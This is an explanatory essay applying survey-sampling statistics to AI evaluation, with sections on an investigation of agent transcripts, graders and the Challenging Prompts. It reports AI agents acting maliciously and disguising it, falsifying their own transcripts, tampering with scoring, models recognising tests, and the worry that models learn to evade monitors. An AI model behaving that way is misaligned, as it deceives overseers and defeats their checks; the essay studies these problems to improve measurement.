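The gaps in the transcripts are also unevenly spread. Some transcripts end before the agent finished, and the investigators suspect this is one reason they saw so little of what agents did when submitting their work. A dataset with 90% of the activity could therefore contain much less than 90% of the evidence about submissions.

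### AI agents as readers

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but acknowledge that they often had to rely on the agents' judgement.

Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary processing errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes a similar problem, in which models that scan transcripts sometimes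 report content that clearly isn't there. The guide recommends making the scanner cite the passage so that a person can look it up.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and citations don't help with this. In one case, an agent had acted maliciously and disguised what it was doing, but the analyst's summary didn't make this clear. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action. A summary like the first analyst's can mislead without containing a false statement, as can written reasoning that leaves out a cause.

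This error probably skews the findings in one direction, unlike an overlooked file. Wijk and colleagues worry that the anecdotes in their report make the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their coordination too impressive. As with panels of graders, adding more analysts of the same kind wouldn't correct this. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the second set, and Dubois and colleagues list a model's favouritism towards its own output among the biases that evaluators should measure. The investigators noticed no case of an analyst lying to them, but aren't confident they would have detected one.

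The analysts' counts also depended on definitions. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their transcripts, but the investigators think the classifier interpreted the question narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scoring. Most of the difference is probably a matter of validity, since the two figures measure different things.

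Another search looked for agents that considered warning a human. It returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents warned anyone. The investigators could easily check ten hits by hand, but missed cases are much harder to find because they are scattered among all the transcripts that the search did not flag. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare incidents to concentrate on avoiding such misses. Dubois and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of unflagged transcripts too, ideally without knowing what the scanner decided. In the guide's example, a search of cybersecurity tests for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed clear refusals that contained none of them.

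A validation sample can be unrepresentative. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating is easy. The largest error was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI later supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. This is better evidence, but the sample is small.

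Critics of log analysis object that it replaces one unreliable measurement with another, because the readers of long transcripts are also AI models. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The investigation only partly supports this reply. Specific searches were useful but missed known cases, and when the investigators asked an AI analyst to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up. The investigators believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but no human could have read the material in six days.

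### Falsified records

Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. Survey organisations have a comparable problem with interviewers who invent interviews to save work, and usually deal with it by contacting some of the respondents to ask whether the interview took place.

In a survey, contacting the respondent again provides independent evidence because the respondent has no reason to protect a dishonest interviewer. The agents in the transcripts had falsified their own records, so asking them again would be of little use. The evidence has to come from a record that the agents could not alter. The copy of the message board partly served this purpose, because the investigators could compare an agent's posts with its transcript.

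The investigators found too few falsified entries to change the main results. Even if every affected transcript had been wrongly counted as a participant in the attack, the total would fall only from about 700 to about 600. But 7% is a minimum, because the search missed some cases that the investigators knew about. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, which is only moderately reassuring, since subtle ones are harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had managed extensive falsification, some cases of intermediate size should also have turned up. This is reasonable, but it depends on agents progressing gradually and on the AI analysts recognising the intermediate cases.

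### Access and publication

OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern of incidents. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, although OpenAI provided more data when they pointed out gaps. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

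METR wants outside investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators in this case eventually had only nearly complete transcripts and some interviews. They could reconstruct what the agents did, but without the model, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the situation and measure how often agents join in.

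OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted the computing credits. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

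Readers can learn from these disclosures where to be careful, but they can't correct for the omissions. AI analysts found most of the excerpts that readers see, the investigators chose which to include, and OpenAI approved them. The excerpts show that some agents reasoned in a certain way, but not how many did. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts with private or commercially sensitive details removed. A second team could then draw a random sample from the 1,300 transcripts and have people label it.

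## What the cases share, and when recorded responses misstate behaviour

The first transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts share a weakness as evidence of how common a behaviour is. Both were more likely to include a case if it contained the behaviour someone later wanted to count.

A rate calculated from a record is biased if a case's chance of entering the record is correlated with the behaviour being measured. The rate is too high if misbehaviour makes a case more likely to enter, and too low if it makes a case less likely to enter, as when an assistant refuses the prompts on which it would have deceived. Missing cases that are unrelated to the behaviour only make the estimate noisier.

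The magazine that mispredicted the 1936 US presidential election sent its poll to 10 million people and got about 2.4 million replies. Its mailing lists left out many poorer voters, but according to research cited in *balance*, the main problem was probably that people who strongly disliked Franklin Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their answers.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses this condition as an exact formula:

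recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of all cases that enter the record, σ is the standard deviation of the behaviour across all cases, and ρ is the correlation between entering the record and the behaviour. The error equals the covariance between entering the record and the behaviour, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The formula requires no assumption about how the record came about, and it is equivalent to the non-response formula.

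Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations and misbehaves in 1% of them. The developer stores one million, and the correlation between storage and misbehaviour is 0.005. Then f is 0.01, σ is √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995, and the error is

0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.0995 ≈ 0.005

The recorded rate is therefore about 1.5% instead of 1%. Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means here that conversations with misbehaviour are about 1.5 times as likely to be stored as the others. A button for reporting bad replies could easily have that effect. The usual 95% interval would run from about 1.47% to 1.52%, well above the true rate.

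The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would typically be as far from the truth:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

So an estimate from the million transcripts is no more accurate than one from about 400 randomly chosen transcripts. Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of this size, about −0.005, between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

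Under the formula, the error shrinks as the record grows only if ρ stays the same. If the developer stores ten million conversations and still stores misbehaviour 1.5 times as often, the recorded rate remains about 1.5%, while ρ rises to about 0.017.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the record alone, because it also depends on the cases outside the record. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations, which provided the missing information. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14 points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was 4.2 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained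 the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10 in April.

### When the recorded value is wrong

In *Big data, big problems*, the researchers who run the Facebook survey replied to an earlier version of that paper. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but objected that Meng's formula ignores measurement error. In one of their examples, half of a population is vaccinated, but everyone in a random sample claims to be because the interviewer intimidates them, so the recorded rate is 100%. Anyone who calculates ρ from this error will wrongly conclude that the sample was badly selected.

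In their other example, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer wrongly. The recorded rate is 50%, which happens to match the true rate, so the calculated ρ is zero even though the selection is severely biased.

Meng acknowledges that the formula applies only when the recorded values can be trusted. When they can't, the error has two parts:

total error = average error in the recorded values + selection error

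In the example with a million transcripts, the selection error is +0.5 percentage points. A grader that overlooked a third of the recorded misbehaviour would bring the rate back down to about 1%, so the published figure would be right by accident. If the developer then fixed only the grader, the figure would become less accurate.

For self-reports, the selection error can be close to zero while the measurement error is large. The models in Contreras's personality study rarely refused a question, yet their answers barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour.

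### The nine cases compared

| Case | Dominant error | Likely direction | Would more of the same data help? | Trustworthy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT forecasts | Measurement, from an unrealistic test environment | More forecasts too low than too high | Only for rare failures | Real use after release, but with the same grader |
| Disqualified software runs | Non-response | Ability too low if the runs count as failures, unclear if the evaluator discards them | Only repeat runs under clearer rules | None for the missing outcomes |
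| Refused political questions | Non-response | Unknown | No | None, and there may be no answer to find |
| Personality questionnaires | Measurement | Differs by trait and model | More models would help, more repetitions wouldn't | Human ratings of replies, though noisy |
| Predictions of own behaviour | Measurement | Harmful behaviour understated | No | Measured rates in the same situations |
| Questions about lying | Measurement | Too few admissions from models trained to deny, too many where lies are rare | No | Only for lies that researchers planted |
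| Recognised tests | Measurement, because the test changes the behaviour | Often too little misbehaviour, sometimes too much | No | Real use, after release |
| AI graders | Processing | Failure rate too high when failures are rare, too low when they are common | More graders help somewhat, more replies hardly at all | Human labels, if there are enough |
| Hugging Face transcripts | Coverage at first, then processing | Reasoning too innocent, coordination too impressive | Yes, until the record was nearly complete | The message board, for posts only |

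In most of these cases, the largest known error comes from measurement or processing, which Meng's formula doesn't cover. This may be partly because researchers can check for those errors more easily. A developer can compare a grader with human labels in an afternoon, but has no easy way to learn about conversations it never stored.

Choosing prompts because they led to failures in the past is likely to raise a measured misbehaviour rate, while a model's recognition that it is being tested is likely to lower it. In Williams and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.4's failure rate for harassment was more than 300 times higher on the Challenging Prompts than in real use. Even if the model had recognised the test and behaved better, the measured rate would still have been too high unless recognition prevented nearly all of the failures. Ordinary requests in an obviously artificial setting lack this upward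 bias, so the measured rate could easily be too low.

A biased rate can still be useful for comparisons. *Big data, big problems* argues that a steady bias leaves trends and rankings largely intact, and that the Facebook survey existed to detect trends. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, far more than the survey's effective sample size for the national average.

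The Challenging Prompts show that this argument holds for some behaviours but not for others. Over three successive releases, the failure rate on the harassment prompts rose, fell and rose again, and so did the rate in real use. For violent wrongdoing, the two rates moved in opposite directions all three times. OpenAI couldn't have known before release which category's results to trust.

Training can also change the bias. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) treats the model's fairly open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Suppose two successive models both misbehave in 2% of sessions, but monitors catch 80% of the older model's misbehaviour and 40% of the newer one's. The recorded rate would halve, from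 1.6% to 0.8%, even though both models misbehave equally often.

### Random sampling from logs

Random sampling is the most direct remedy for selection bias because it makes a case's chance of entering the sample independent of the behaviour. Some correlation between selection and behaviour remains by chance, typically about 1/√N in a population of N cases. For 100 million conversations, this is 0.0001, a fiftieth of the correlation in the earlier example. A random sample of only 10,000 conversations would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an error of 0.5 points from the million stored conversations.

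The developer needs a complete log, or at least a complete list of conversations to draw from. Suppose a fifth of conversations are missing from the log, and the model misbehaves in 2% of those and 0.75% of the rest. The true rate is 1%, but the estimate will settle at 0.75% however many logged conversations the developer samples. OpenAI's study has this limitation because it excludes some users, including those who opt out.

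Logs also can't contain a new model's own conversations before its release, so OpenAI has to replay old ones. Random sampling doesn't correct measurement error.

### Weighting to known totals

An evaluator who can't sample at random but knows the make-up of real use can correct the sample afterwards by weighting it. Suppose 80% of 1,000 test transcripts concern coding and 20% concern personal advice, while in real use the shares are 30% and 70%. The assistant deceives in 1% of the coding transcripts and 5% of the advice transcripts.

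- Unweighted rate: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%
- Weighted rate: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

Each advice transcript now counts 3.5 times and each coding transcript 0.375 times. This makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on only 200 transcripts. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample is about as precise as an evenly weighted sample of 390.

Weighting works only if the evaluator can classify test transcripts and real use in the same way, and if the transcripts in each group resemble real use of that kind. If the advice transcripts are mostly about choosing a birthday present, while real users ask about divorce, the evaluator will be weighting the wrong rate.

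Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. *balance* gives the example of a survey of North America that reaches only people in the United States, whose responses can't be weighted to represent Canadians. Similarly, chat transcripts can't be weighted to estimate how a model behaves as an agent with access to files.

The vaccination surveys show that weighting can reduce bias but may not remove it. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people with at most a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults. Because these people were less likely to be vaccinated, their underrepresentation explains part of the error. The Census Bureau's survey weighted by both education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Its respondents may have differed from other people with the same education and race, or some may have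 given false answers.

### Validation samples

Only a validation sample, of these remedies, can detect measurement error. It requires a more trustworthy measurement, but not a perfect one. Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that the official vaccination counts were wrong by 5% or 10%, and evaluators could do the same with human labels.

A validation sample can provide the error rates needed to correct a grader's results. This method fails when misbehaviour is very rare, when the checked cases differ from the rest, or when there is no better measurement to check against, as with reports about feelings.

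Meng also suggests using validation to learn from past errors. After an election, pollsters can calculate ρ and use it as a guide to the next one. A developer could do something similar after each release. The table shows Williams and colleagues' simulated and actual rates of harassment per 100,000 replies.

| Model | Simulation | Real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
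| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the average ratio for the two earlier models gives about 68, much closer to the actual 63.4. But this is a favourable example chosen with hindsight. For hate, the simulation was too low for GPT-5.1 (20.2 against 38.0) and too high for GPT-5.2 (27.6 against 17.8), so past errors would have been a poor basis for correcting later forecasts. The correction also keeps any mistakes the grader makes in both simulated and real conversations.

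Worst-case bounds, another survey method, transfer easily to AI data because they don't depend on why data are missing. Indirect questions have been less successful because they help only if the model has the information.

### Where the analogy breaks

**A model can be copied and asked the same question again with no memory of the first time.** This mostly makes the problem easier, because evaluators can measure how much answers vary by chance or isolate the effect of a single word in a prompt. But repeating a question can't reveal an error that recurs every time, and evaluators can repeat it only while the developer keeps the model available, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

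Copies of a model aren't independent respondents, which makes it harder to generalise from their responses. Sen and colleagues warn against treating every digital trace as if it came from a different person, and a thousand transcripts from one model raise the same problem for claims about models in general. Different models may not be independent either. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other models correlated with a given model's behaviour at 0.89 for reward hacking, but at −0.09 for breaking an airline's policy. Testing another model may therefore add little information about which situations invite reward hacking, but a good deal about the airline tests. Where models behave alike, a developer can use older models to predict some of a new model's behaviour before testing it.

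**A model may have been trained on the questions.** If so, a correct or well-behaved answer may only show that it remembers the test. Private or newly written questions reduce this risk, but they don't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised transcripts of private tests about as easily as those of public ones. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully remove the training risk either. OpenAI's sample comes from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, so some of those conversations could in principle have become training data.

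**An answer may not reflect a stable state.** This is probably the most serious difference, because survey methods generally assume that there is a true value to recover. If a model agrees with a policy in one wording and rejects it in another, a larger sample will make the average of the two answers more precise, but that average may not match any opinion the model holds.

Behaviour can be unstable too. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of their tests, and models' behaviour in these scenarios correlated with their behaviour in the original tests at only 0.14 on average. Showing the scenario writer the exact test items didn't help (0.11). The new scenarios may have been poor imitations, and the correlation was much higher for staged misconduct such as blackmail (0.56). Still, a model's behaviour in one set of situations usually only weakly predicted its behaviour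 in another set meant to be equivalent.

An evaluator can avoid part of this difficulty by asking a narrower question than "How honest is this model?", which may have no single answer. For example, the evaluator could ask in what share of next month's customer service conversations the assistant will lie. That share is a definite number whether or not the assistant has a stable tendency to lie.
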